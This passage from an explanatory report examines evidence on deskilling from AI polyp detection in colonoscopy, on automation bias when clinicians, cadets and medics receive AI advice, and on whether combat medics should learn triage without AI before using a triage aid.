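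In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that the numbers were small and that endoscopists are least likely to need help with large growths, so the patients probably differed in some way that the matching had missed. They report invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without CADe and 0.7% with it, based on 31 and 16 cases, but 31 cases among 2,356 patients is 1.3%. They also report high-grade adenomas in 4.6% of patients without CADe, but the 79 cases they count would be 3.4%, barely above the 3.1% with CADe. If the counts are right, Henry and East's argument depends mainly on a difference of 15 cancers.

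### The Norwegian study

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics who worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

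The Norwegian researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. They used this measure instead of ADR.

| | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more while using CADe. Their rate of 36.3% afterwards overstates how much of the improvement lasted, because the better performers did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates to begin with, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If each endoscopist had done the same share as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%. The researchers' own model, which allows for differences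 between endoscopists, also showed essentially no change.

The experienced group didn't benefit from CADe. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these endoscopists may have disliked the software and not used it effectively, which would fit what late-career endoscopists told Barkun and colleagues. If so, the absence of deskilling in this group is weak evidence that people who do come to depend on an aid would keep their skills.

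The study also doesn't exclude a modest loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%. The Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89, from a starting rate of 28.4%, corresponds to a final rate between about 17% and 26%. Both studies are therefore compatible with a fall to 24% or 25%. The difference between the Polish and Norwegian results could also be chance, since a rough comparison of the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07.

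The Norwegian odds ratio for experienced endoscopists isn't adjusted for changes in patients. In the last phase, fewer of their patients were having follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and such patients have more polyps than most. Adjustment might therefore have made the small decline even smaller.

### Why the three studies may disagree

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
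| Outcome | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided work | On days between AI days | In rooms without AI | After removal of the AI |
| Exposure to AI | About 3 months | Up to 3 years | About 180 colonoscopies each for the experienced group |
| Unaided performance | Fell | Did not fall | No clear change |

Different outcome measures could explain part of the disagreement. CADe mostly helps with tiny growths, so endoscopists may stop looking for those in particular. A decline limited to growths under 5 millimeters would lower ADR in Poland but wouldn't appear in the Norwegian figures. The stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this idea. If it's right, the loss may matter less to patients than the fall in ADR suggests, since tiny adenomas rarely become dangerous.

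Pedersen and colleagues favor timing as the explanation. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all and had time to readjust. For the experienced group, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with CADe, so any loss of vigilance might have disappeared by then. The Japanese study is a problem for this explanation because its endoscopists also alternated, for much longer, without a measurable decline. The three-year trend may have hidden a dip in the first months, but nobody has shown that.

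If skill fades gradually, length of exposure doesn't explain the pattern either. The decline appeared after the shortest exposure, and the Norwegian specialists did several times as many counted colonoscopies with CADe as the Polish specialists did.

The patients also differed in that inflammatory bowel disease accounted for 13% of the Norwegian colonoscopies, while the Polish and Japanese researchers excluded people with the disease. It can change how precancerous tissue looks, and the software may not have learned to recognize the altered tissue. The clinics also used different products, although Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison that found only minor differences between manufacturers.

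Thousands of colonoscopies don't make up for having few endoscopists. In Norway, three of the experienced endoscopists got worse and three got better. Six other endoscopists might have shown a clear loss or a clear gain, because two or three people with unusual habits could change the result of a study this size.

There is even less evidence on trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of only six endoscopists, and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with CADe than for those who had trained without it. An editorial published with the VA trial warned that CADe could become a crutch that hides trainees' poor skills until someone removes it, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. The Norwegian study can't show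 whether this happens, because even its least experienced participants had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the software.

The VA trial had nearly the right design for testing deskilling, with hundreds of endoscopists and a randomized comparison group. But its records didn't show which colonoscopies used CADe, so Dominitz and colleagues couldn't separate unaided from aided performance. A future trial could give CADe to some clinics and not others, then periodically test the endoscopists in both groups without it.

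### Which result matters most for medics?

A medic whose tablet fails during an attack would be more like the Polish endoscopists than the Norwegian ones, because the medic would not have months to readjust. The medic would have even less warning than the endoscopists, who knew at the start of a colonoscopy that the software was off.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the software switched off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees. But if AI really caused the decline in the Polish study, manual practice alone may not be enough to preserve skills, including triage skills, because the Polish endoscopists were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. They may have lacked feedback, since an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. In a drill with simulated casualties, medics can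 find out straight away which ones they got wrong.

No one has tested whether that would be enough. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes Mori as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

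## What happens when medics and other emergency responders get AI advice?

No published experiment appears to have tested how often combat medics follow wrong AI triage advice. The main research program on medics and AI has measured whether they trust an AI's decisions, but not whether they notice its mistakes. In studies of other groups, paramedics triaged much more accurately with a simple digital aid, and military cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did. Combat medics are probably easier to mislead than hospital specialists. But they do so little triage in peacetime that an AI has less everyday practice to replace, and it is more likely to harm their skills by taking over the few drills they get.

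### Would a medic hand decisions to an AI?

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, runs a program called In the Moment to find out whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that shares their priorities. It focuses on triage dilemmas with no accepted right answer, such as whether a medic should treat an injured attacker or the victim first, or whether to favor a casualty from the medic's own unit over another with similar injuries.

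Participants first work through these dilemmas, and researchers score how strongly each person leans one way or the other. The researchers then set an AI to match or oppose those leanings. They show its decisions to the participant without revealing that an AI made them, and ask how much the participant trusts the decision-maker and how willing they would be to delegate to it. DARPA (2022) originally planned to include decisions by a human triage professional as a control.

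In this research, a decision is "correct" if it fits a particular person. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes the program's dataset, in which each possible answer has a label such as high or low risk aversion. The AI succeeds if it picks the answer that matches its target.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the most relevant results in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 military medical staff, including 52 combat medics, and analyzed data from 64. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so similarity explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an AI matched to them and an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. The program's target for its second phase was also 85%,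 according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, a company that builds some of the software.

Earlier results were weaker. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 32 people, including military medics, nurses and paramedics, in which similarity did not significantly predict trust. After the researchers changed the scenarios, similarity predicted trust for one priority, saving as many lives as possible, but not for another, favoring casualties likely to recover well. It predicted trust for the second priority only when they rescored the same answers with a new method. Trying several methods makes a chance finding more likely, so the later study by McVay and colleagues is better evidence.

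In October 2025, Dstl, the British government's defense laboratory, used DARPA's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton. According to Dstl's March 2026 account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants answered dilemmas at a desktop computer and then in virtual reality, with simulated mass casualties. They then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it. The "lead medic" was an AI that researchers had set to share or oppose the participants' priorities, but participants learned that it was an AI only after the exercise. The account includes no results.

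These experiments can't show whether medics would catch wrong advice. If the AI treats the victim before the attacker, a participant who agrees has not made an error. Participants also didn't know they were judging a machine, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would respond to advice from a tablet. To measure automation bias, researchers would have to include casualties whose triage category experts agree on, tell participants that the advice comes from an AI, and make some of it wrong.

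High trust in a triage AI could be a warning sign, because people may trust it for agreeing with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians with no medical training to rate an AI's triage decisions. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations of the AI's reasoning mainly increased trust among people who already agreed with it. If medics also judge an aid by whether it agrees with them, a medic who has misjudged a casualty will trust an aid that makes the same mistake and doubt one that is right.

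The program's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to develop AI that makes decisions without human supervision. Smith and colleagues argue that such AI is urgently needed when decisions must be made within seconds. While the AI was working, a medic's ability to catch errors would matter less, but the medic would get no triage practice.

### Responders make many mistakes without an aid

The best experiment on triage aids for emergency responders tested a simple app, not AI. In *Technical Support by Smart Glasses During a Mass Casualty Incident*, Follmann, Ohligs and colleagues (2019) had 31 German paramedics triage 12 actors after a simulated explosion. The researchers had just taught all the paramedics a triage method called PRIOR and given them a pocket card summarizing it. One group worked without further help. A second wore smart glasses that displayed the method's yes-or-no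 questions one at a time and gave a category at the end. A third wore glasses with a camera so that an emergency physician elsewhere could help them decide.

| | Paramedics | Correct categories | Time per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20 | 58% | 16.6 seconds |
| Questions on smart glasses | 7 | 92% | 37.0 seconds |
| Remote physician | 4 | 90% | 35.0 seconds |

The aided groups were very small, but the improvement was large. Nobody in the unaided group used the pocket card. Many were visibly nervous and developed what the researchers call tunnel vision. Most of their errors were over-triage. The glasses may have helped mainly by making people follow a method they had learned half an hour earlier.

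The extra time could matter in combat. At these speeds, sorting 40 casualties would take about 11 minutes without the aid and 25 with it. But paramedics would put about 37 in the right category with the aid, compared with 23 without it. The experiment didn't test automation bias, because the app gave wrong advice only if the paramedic answered a question wrongly or pressed the wrong thing.

Other studies suggest that people often triage badly on their own. *Performance of Sieve versus SwissPre Prehospital Triage Algorithms* describes a web-based simulation in which participants using one standard method sorted an average of 17.1 of 30 casualties correctly, and those using another sorted 15.5. *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* reports that guideline-based tools under-triage 10% to 35% of severely injured patients in ordinary ambulance work.

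Some of these errors may be reasonable judgments. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* found that heart rate, blood pressure and the severity of simulated wounds influenced how clinicians applied START, which uses a few simpler checks. A clinician who departs from START because of a severe abdominal wound makes an error by the study's standard, but might have helped a real patient.

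Even so, the case for an aid is strong. Umlauf and colleagues expect a large war to combine heavy casualties with disrupted evacuation, so that medics would face complex triage decisions repeatedly. A tired medic working alone will make mistakes too. Suppose a medic chooses the right category for 58% of casualties without advice, 92% with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. By the simple break-even formula, an aid would improve this medic's accuracy if its advice were right more than about half the time. The 25% is a guess, because nobody has measured how medics perform with wrong advice.

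Researchers have missed chances to measure how AI advice affects responders' decisions. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* reports a test of a system that uses sensors to monitor soldiers, then assigns triage levels and alerts medical staff. Its developers checked that it could do this under realistic conditions, but did not study how medics responded to its errors. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai already use an AI that recommends an urgency level from patients' vital signs and complaints. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses there who had used the AI for at least three months. It asked whether they intended to use the AI, but not about their mistakes.

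### Military users and wrong advice

Soldiers have received wrong AI advice in experiments on identifying and attacking targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

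In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The risk from wrong advice is higher than these percentages because the advice was right in about half of the trials. The researchers' model predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In untimed practice they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did barely better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, although five practice pictures measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took part three years before the cadets, when fewer people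 had used AI.

The study's researchers also seem to have counted keeping a right answer as rejecting right advice. They report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials must have had right advice, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. But most cadets would have answered correctly before they saw the advice, so they had nothing to change. The 45% figure therefore doesn't show that distrust is a far bigger problem than automation bias.

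Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel, where *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on advice because it comes from a machine, especially when a strike would endanger many civilians. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, says legal and ethical writing on military AI often assumes automation bias and overlooks aversion.

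Reluctance to follow AI advice in targeting may not carry over to triage. An officer who distrusts a recommended strike can decline to approve it, which is usually the cautious choice, but a medic has no equivalent because leaving a casualty unsorted is dangerous. Medics might still resist an aid that labels someone expectant, since accepting the label could mean letting that person die.

AI also seems to influence people less when they can see the evidence for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labeled people and objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes where participants felt sure of what they saw. A medic may therefore ignore a tablet's rating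 of "minimal" for a casualty whose leg is obviously bleeding, but accept "delayed" for one who is bleeding internally.

### Which hospital findings should apply to medics?

Hospital studies show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but medics work in different conditions. Most of these differences should make automation bias worse, although the evidence for some of them is limited.

Time pressure probably makes medics rely more on advice they can read at a glance, as it did slightly in the pathology experiment. It could also make them abandon an aid that slows them down. The paramedics left their cards in their pockets, and medics under fire might also leave an app unused if it doubles the time per casualty.

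Fatigue probably makes medics less accurate on their own and less likely to check advice. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* describes work pressure as a cause of fatigue and lower efficiency among triage nurses. No experiment described here tested how people who were deliberately kept tired respond to wrong advice, so the effect on automation bias is a plausible guess.

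There is better evidence that short training is a risk factor. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more than experienced ones did, and medics have far less training than any radiologist. *AISIM*, a study of general practitioners and radiologists using an AI diagnostic tool, is a partial exception. When all three of the AI's top suggestions were wrong, the odds that a doctor's diagnosis matched one of them were 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it. This effect did not differ significantly by experience, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large difference. Less experienced people also tend to gain the most from correct advice, so medics' short training could increase both the benefit and the harm.

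Medics usually have no equivalent of the second reader in breast screening. The German paramedics did well with a remote physician, and Follmann and colleagues credit this partly to having two people look at each casualty. However, pairs of students in Skitka's experiment made as many errors as students working alone, so the second person may need to judge independently. A remote physician also needs a radio link, which could fail at the same time as the AI.

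Lack of feedback probably makes people more complacent about AI advice. Cohn and colleagues contrast triage with equipment diagnostics, where operators can easily check an AI's advice against clear results. If an AI says a pump is broken, a mechanic can open the pump and look, whereas a medic may have no similar way to check a triage recommendation. This argument fits laboratory research on complacency, but nobody has compared medics who received feedback with medics who did not.

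The last difference is that the AI will probably give wrong advice more often if casualties are unlike the patients in its training data. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites research from Lebanon in which triage systems needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, language and culture. Sensors can also introduce errors. Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, as *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* points out, so an aid that relied on them could under-triage those casualties.

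Difficult cases can cause the same problem. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that advises on treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better overall than the doctors' decisions, but it performed significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions with the AI's advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

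That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without advice. They also had years of specialist training to draw on when the AI was wrong. A medic with little experience of real casualties would be less likely to notice the error.

### Why the few drills matter so much

The evidence on deskilling applies less directly to medics than the evidence on automation bias does. The endoscopists in the Polish study had a well-practiced skill that could decline, but most medics don't have a well-practiced triage skill. A medic who triages no casualties between January and June has no practice for a tablet to replace, so any decline in those months is ordinary skill decay.

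Medics can still lose unaided practice if they use the tablet in drills. Suppose a unit holds two mass-casualty exercises a year, and each medic sorts 12 casualties in each one. If medics use the tablet in both, they go from making 24 unaided decisions a year to making none. Commanders would have an understandable reason to use the tablet in every exercise, since soldiers are supposed to train with the equipment they will carry.

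An aid could also reduce the number of casualties each medic practices on. At the speeds in the German experiment, a medic would sort about 36 casualties in ten minutes without the smart glasses but only 16 with them. A faster aid would avoid this problem, but might leave the medic with less to do for each casualty.

How much practice a medic loses depends on the aid's design. The smart glasses made paramedics check each casualty and answer every question, so using them may have been practice at examining people, and perhaps at remembering the method. An aid that takes readings from a wearable sensor and displays a category doesn't require the medic to examine the casualty or remember the method. Two aids with the same accuracy could have very different effects on medics' skills.

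In a long war, medics might triage every day with an aid, much as endoscopists look for polyps every day with one, and could lose skills they had gained in combat. The conflicting endoscopy results would then become more relevant, as would how often medics still worked without the aid.

A unit could issue the aid for combat and still protect its medics' skills by running some peacetime drills without it. Medics would also need some drills in which the aid gives wrong advice, because they are unlikely to learn to spot its mistakes if it is always right in training.

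## Should medics learn triage without AI first?

Medics should probably learn to triage without AI first, mainly because they may lose access to it in combat. The evidence that early AI use prevents learning is weak. In short experiments with math and reading problems, people who practiced with an AI that gave them answers did worse once it was gone. Medical trainees who learned with AI have done as well as or better than others on later tests without it, but those studies were small and had serious weaknesses. None of this research involved medics.

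### The case for starting by hand

Beginners can't check an AI's advice against judgment they haven't yet developed. A medic who has sorted many simulated casualties without AI may notice that a faint, racing pulse doesn't fit a tablet's label of "delayed". The label seems fine to a trainee who has always followed the tablet and never had to decide what such a pulse means.

Medics who learn triage with AI from the start might never acquire the skill themselves, a problem called never-skilling. According to Cottingham (2026), Nan Liu's research team thinks this happens in three ways. The AI may supply the answers, so learners never work them out. Learners may not discover when to trust the AI and when to check it. They may also stop noticing when they are unsure. Beginners are bad at judging their own performance even without AI. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites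 a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done.

Instructors could miss the problem if trainees always have the aid during exams. A trainee who copies an aid that is right for 85% of casualties will score 85%, even if he or she can't sort casualties at all without it.

Someone who can do a task alone won't necessarily use AI well. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes an experiment in which some of 140 radiologists read chest X-rays worse with AI than without it, and years of experience didn't predict who would benefit. But all 140 were already radiologists, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who never learned to work alone.

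Never-skilling is still mostly a prediction. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat calls the account by Liu's team a risk model and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking.

### Practice with an AI that gives answers

The best evidence that AI can interfere with practice comes from outside medicine. Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults in total. Some participants practiced with a chatbot that would give them the answer if they asked, and the others practiced alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The effect size in the table is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2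 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Task | People analyzed | Solved alone after AI practice | Solved alone after unaided practice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the unaided group and only 3% of the AI group, so the unaided group kept fewer weak participants. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before practice began, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

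People who had used the AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the unaided group. Extra skipping accounted for about half of the gap in correct answers in all three experiments, although the difference in skipping in the second could be due to chance. Participants lost no money by skipping, but medics have strong reasons to keep trying, so this part of the gap may be smaller in triage. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers, which effort alone might not prevent.

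These experiments didn't test never-skilling directly, because the participants had presumably learned fractions and reading at school. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems followed immediately. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over a 16-week course.

How people used the chatbot may matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the unaided group's 77%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference may not mean that hints are safer than answers. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, far more than the unaided group, although both had practiced without AI help. The people who avoided the chatbot were probably more able or more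 motivated, and those who asked only for hints may have been too.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with high school students by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues summarize. Students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

### What medical trainees learned with AI

In three studies, medical and dental trainees learned with or without AI and were then tested without it. None of the studies found that AI made trainees worse.

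| Learners | What the AI did in training | Unaided test | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 medical students | Highlighted hip fractures on X-rays | Accuracy | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| 79 dental students | Outlined suspected tooth decay on X-rays | Correct answers out of 60 | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| 6 new endoscopists | Marked suspected polyps during colonoscopy | Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |

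In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture*, the students all scored about 76% before training. Those who trained with AI improved by nine percentage points and the others by three. But the AI group also did an extra round of practice, which might have helped them even without the AI's highlighting. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes a similar study of chest X-rays that found no significant difference. Students in that study practiced on only 15 cases, compared with 100 in the hip study, and their AI was less accurate because it had to look for many conditions.

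The dental students took part in a randomized experiment, which makes the comparison fairer. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) taught one group with AI and one without, each for an hour with the same 20 X-rays, and tested them the next day. They concluded that AI training did not impair students' independent work. However, neither group learned anything measurable, as average scores fell slightly from 30.0 to 27.7 with AI and from 28.8 to 27.4 without it. If an hour of teaching has no effect, adding AI to it can hardly do much good or harm. The software also only outlined suspected decay, while the test was on how deep the decay went, so the students still had to work out the answer themselves.

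The AI group and the other group both sped up by about four minutes. Alkattan and colleagues also credit AI training with making students faster because the AI group finished the final test three minutes sooner, but that group had already been almost three minutes faster before the training.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* comes closest to studying people who learn a job with AI from the start. It compared three endoscopists who had trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the researchers then examined each person's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those who had trained with CADe found adenomas in about five percentage points more patients, and sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the other group. The researchers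 suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught the CADe group to inspect the bowel more carefully.

This result is less certain than the total of 6,000 patients makes it seem, because each group had only three endoscopists, and they were not randomly assigned to a type of training. The researchers cite a study in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If endoscopists' true rates had a standard deviation of just five points and the training made no difference, two groups of three would still differ by at least this much about one time in five.

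Norwegian endoscopists with some experience improved while using CADe, but the improvement didn't last after it was removed, contrary to what Pedersen and colleagues had expected.

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) also studied whether trainees gain or lose skill with AI. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, they asked eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, to score lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. Each resident scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with its scores always on the screen. AI reduced their errors, and their agreement with each other rose from 0.67 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

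That shows a benefit while the residents were using the AI. The researchers didn't test them without AI after they had trained with it, so they couldn't measure skill gained or lost. They used "deskilling" to mean uncritically following the AI's mistakes, which is automation bias. When the AI was wrong by more than three points on the 18-point scale, the residents' own errors averaged about 2.8 points, so they weren't simply copying it. But the residents hadn't scored the same X-rays without AI, so the researchers couldn't tell how far it had misled them.

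### How an AI could teach

The argument for using AI early is that it can point out findings that trainees would otherwise miss and so couldn't learn from. In *Impact of an artificial intelligence-aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, six trainees examined 231 patients, and experts then checked them for adenomas the trainees had overlooked. Trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas when they used AI and 38.6% when they didn't.

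AI can also help when experts have little time to teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomized study of breast ultrasound with 12 residents. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The study is too small to show that the software and the expert were equally good, but both seem to have been better than studying alone.

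Chatbots may be more useful for learning facts than for learning judgment. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Urology Medical Education*, students who studied with the DeepSeek chatbot scored 37.4 on questions about basic knowledge, compared with 29 for the control group. On questions about patients' cases, which are more like triage, the difference between students who used AI and those who didn't could have been due to chance.

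An AI that explains its reasoning can also teach people the wrong thing, which some researchers call mis-skilling. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than they were with no explanation. Their confidence also stopped matching how often they were right.

Medics can get most of the benefits of feedback without a triage AI. Instructors who design a simulated casualty know its intended category, so a trainee can choose a category and then see the answer immediately. The unaided groups in the experiments by Liu and colleagues practiced similarly, seeing the correct solution after each mistake. A tutor program could add hints or choose harder cases, but trainees would still have to make the first decision. Training should avoid showing the category before the trainee has thought about the casualty, since that most resembles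 normal use of a triage aid.

### What curricula require

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. At least 90% of the experts who voted supported each of its six statements.

1. Clinicians using AI need basic competency in standard endoscopy.
2. They need to understand basic AI concepts.
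3. Educational programs should include practice with approved systems.
4. Endoscopists should know about automation bias and about the opposite problem, distrust of AI.
5. Their training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI.
6. Clinics should monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after they introduce AI.

The first statement seems to support learning without AI first, but Mori and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend whether AI should be present from the start of training. They also acknowledge that no study directly supports the requirement for basic competency. The statements are expert opinion because the lack of prospective studies prevented them from formally grading the evidence.

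Some endoscopists think it would be a mistake to withhold AI from trainees. In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) compare AI with a device that shows the position of the tube inside the bowel. Trainees learn to combine the device's display with what they see and feel, and they can adapt when they don't have it. Instead of withholding AI, Lei and colleagues would define specific skills for working with it, such as responding to an uncertain prediction. Their comparison may not apply to a triage aid, because a position display leaves the endoscopist to decide what to do, while a recommended triage category can replace the medic's decision.

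Advice for other trainees puts more weight on independent work. The AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, reports guidance that students should use their own brains before checking AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that ultrasound courses keep unaided scanning and interpretation and add lessons on AI. It also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound.

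Schools' experience with calculators offers some reassurance about this approach. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), schools adapted and preserved students' basic math skills, despite fears that calculators would destroy them. The comparison is imperfect because AI increasingly takes over judgment and interpretation as well as calculation.

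### A training sequence for medics

Medics could learn the manual method first, then the AI aid, and then practice with deliberately wrong advice. This order suits triage because SALT has only a few questions. Learning it would delay the introduction of AI much less than in colonoscopy, where a trainee needs hundreds of procedures to become competent.

In the first stage, trainees would sort simulated casualties without AI until they met a fixed standard on cases they hadn't seen. For example, instructors might require trainees to categorize 80% of casualties correctly at a realistic speed, without placing any urgent casualty in a nonurgent group. This standard is only an illustration, and no study has established the right threshold. A brief lesson is unlikely to be enough, since the German paramedics who had just learned a method sorted only 58% of casualties correctly without help. Medics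 would also need to repeat the unaided test later, because the skill will fade.

In the second stage, instructors would introduce the aid and explain which sensors it uses and when they fail, such as when a casualty is cold or in shock. Trainees would still examine each casualty. The instructor would sometimes switch the aid off partway through an exercise, because a battery can fail suddenly. Liu and colleagues also removed their chatbot without warning.

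In the third stage, instructors would plant wrong advice. They might mark a casualty with no wrist pulse as "delayed" or one with a minor wound as urgent. They should also include casualties the aid fails to flag. Afterwards, they would show trainees which errors they missed and which quick check would have revealed each one.

None of the studies of learning with AI compared people who learned by hand and then added AI with people who used AI from the start, so they offer only indirect evidence on the order of the first two stages. The endoscopy study favored training with AI over training without it, though that result is of uncertain value here. The case for manual training first therefore rests mainly on medics' need to be able to sort casualties with the aid off. The simplest way to make sure they can is to test them without the aid before they receive it.

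In Skitka's cockpit experiment, teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. The students used a simulated cockpit only briefly, so the size of the benefit for medics is unknown. Mori and colleagues conclude that no established method eliminates such biases and report that no study, in endoscopy or beyond, has tested training in how to interact with AI. Skitka's experiment is arguably an exception, but it involved neither clinicians nor modern AI.

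Practice with wrong AI advice is promising but has less evidence behind it. Lei and colleagues suggest simulations in which the AI and the trainee disagree, but they give no data on whether these work. Some benefit is reasonable to expect, because noticing a failure can make people start checking automation again.

Medics who practice with wrong advice might also learn to distrust good advice. Mori and colleagues warn that people who see an algorithm make mistakes may disregard it even when it is right. With an aid that is right for 85% of casualties, the hypothetical medic chooses the right category 92% of the time when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong, for an overall accuracy of 84.2%. Suppose practice with wrong advice raises the 40% to 60% but lowers the 92% to 88%. Out of 100 casualties, the medic then makes three more correct decisions when the advice is wrong and 3.4 fewer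 when it is right, so overall accuracy falls slightly, to 83.8%.

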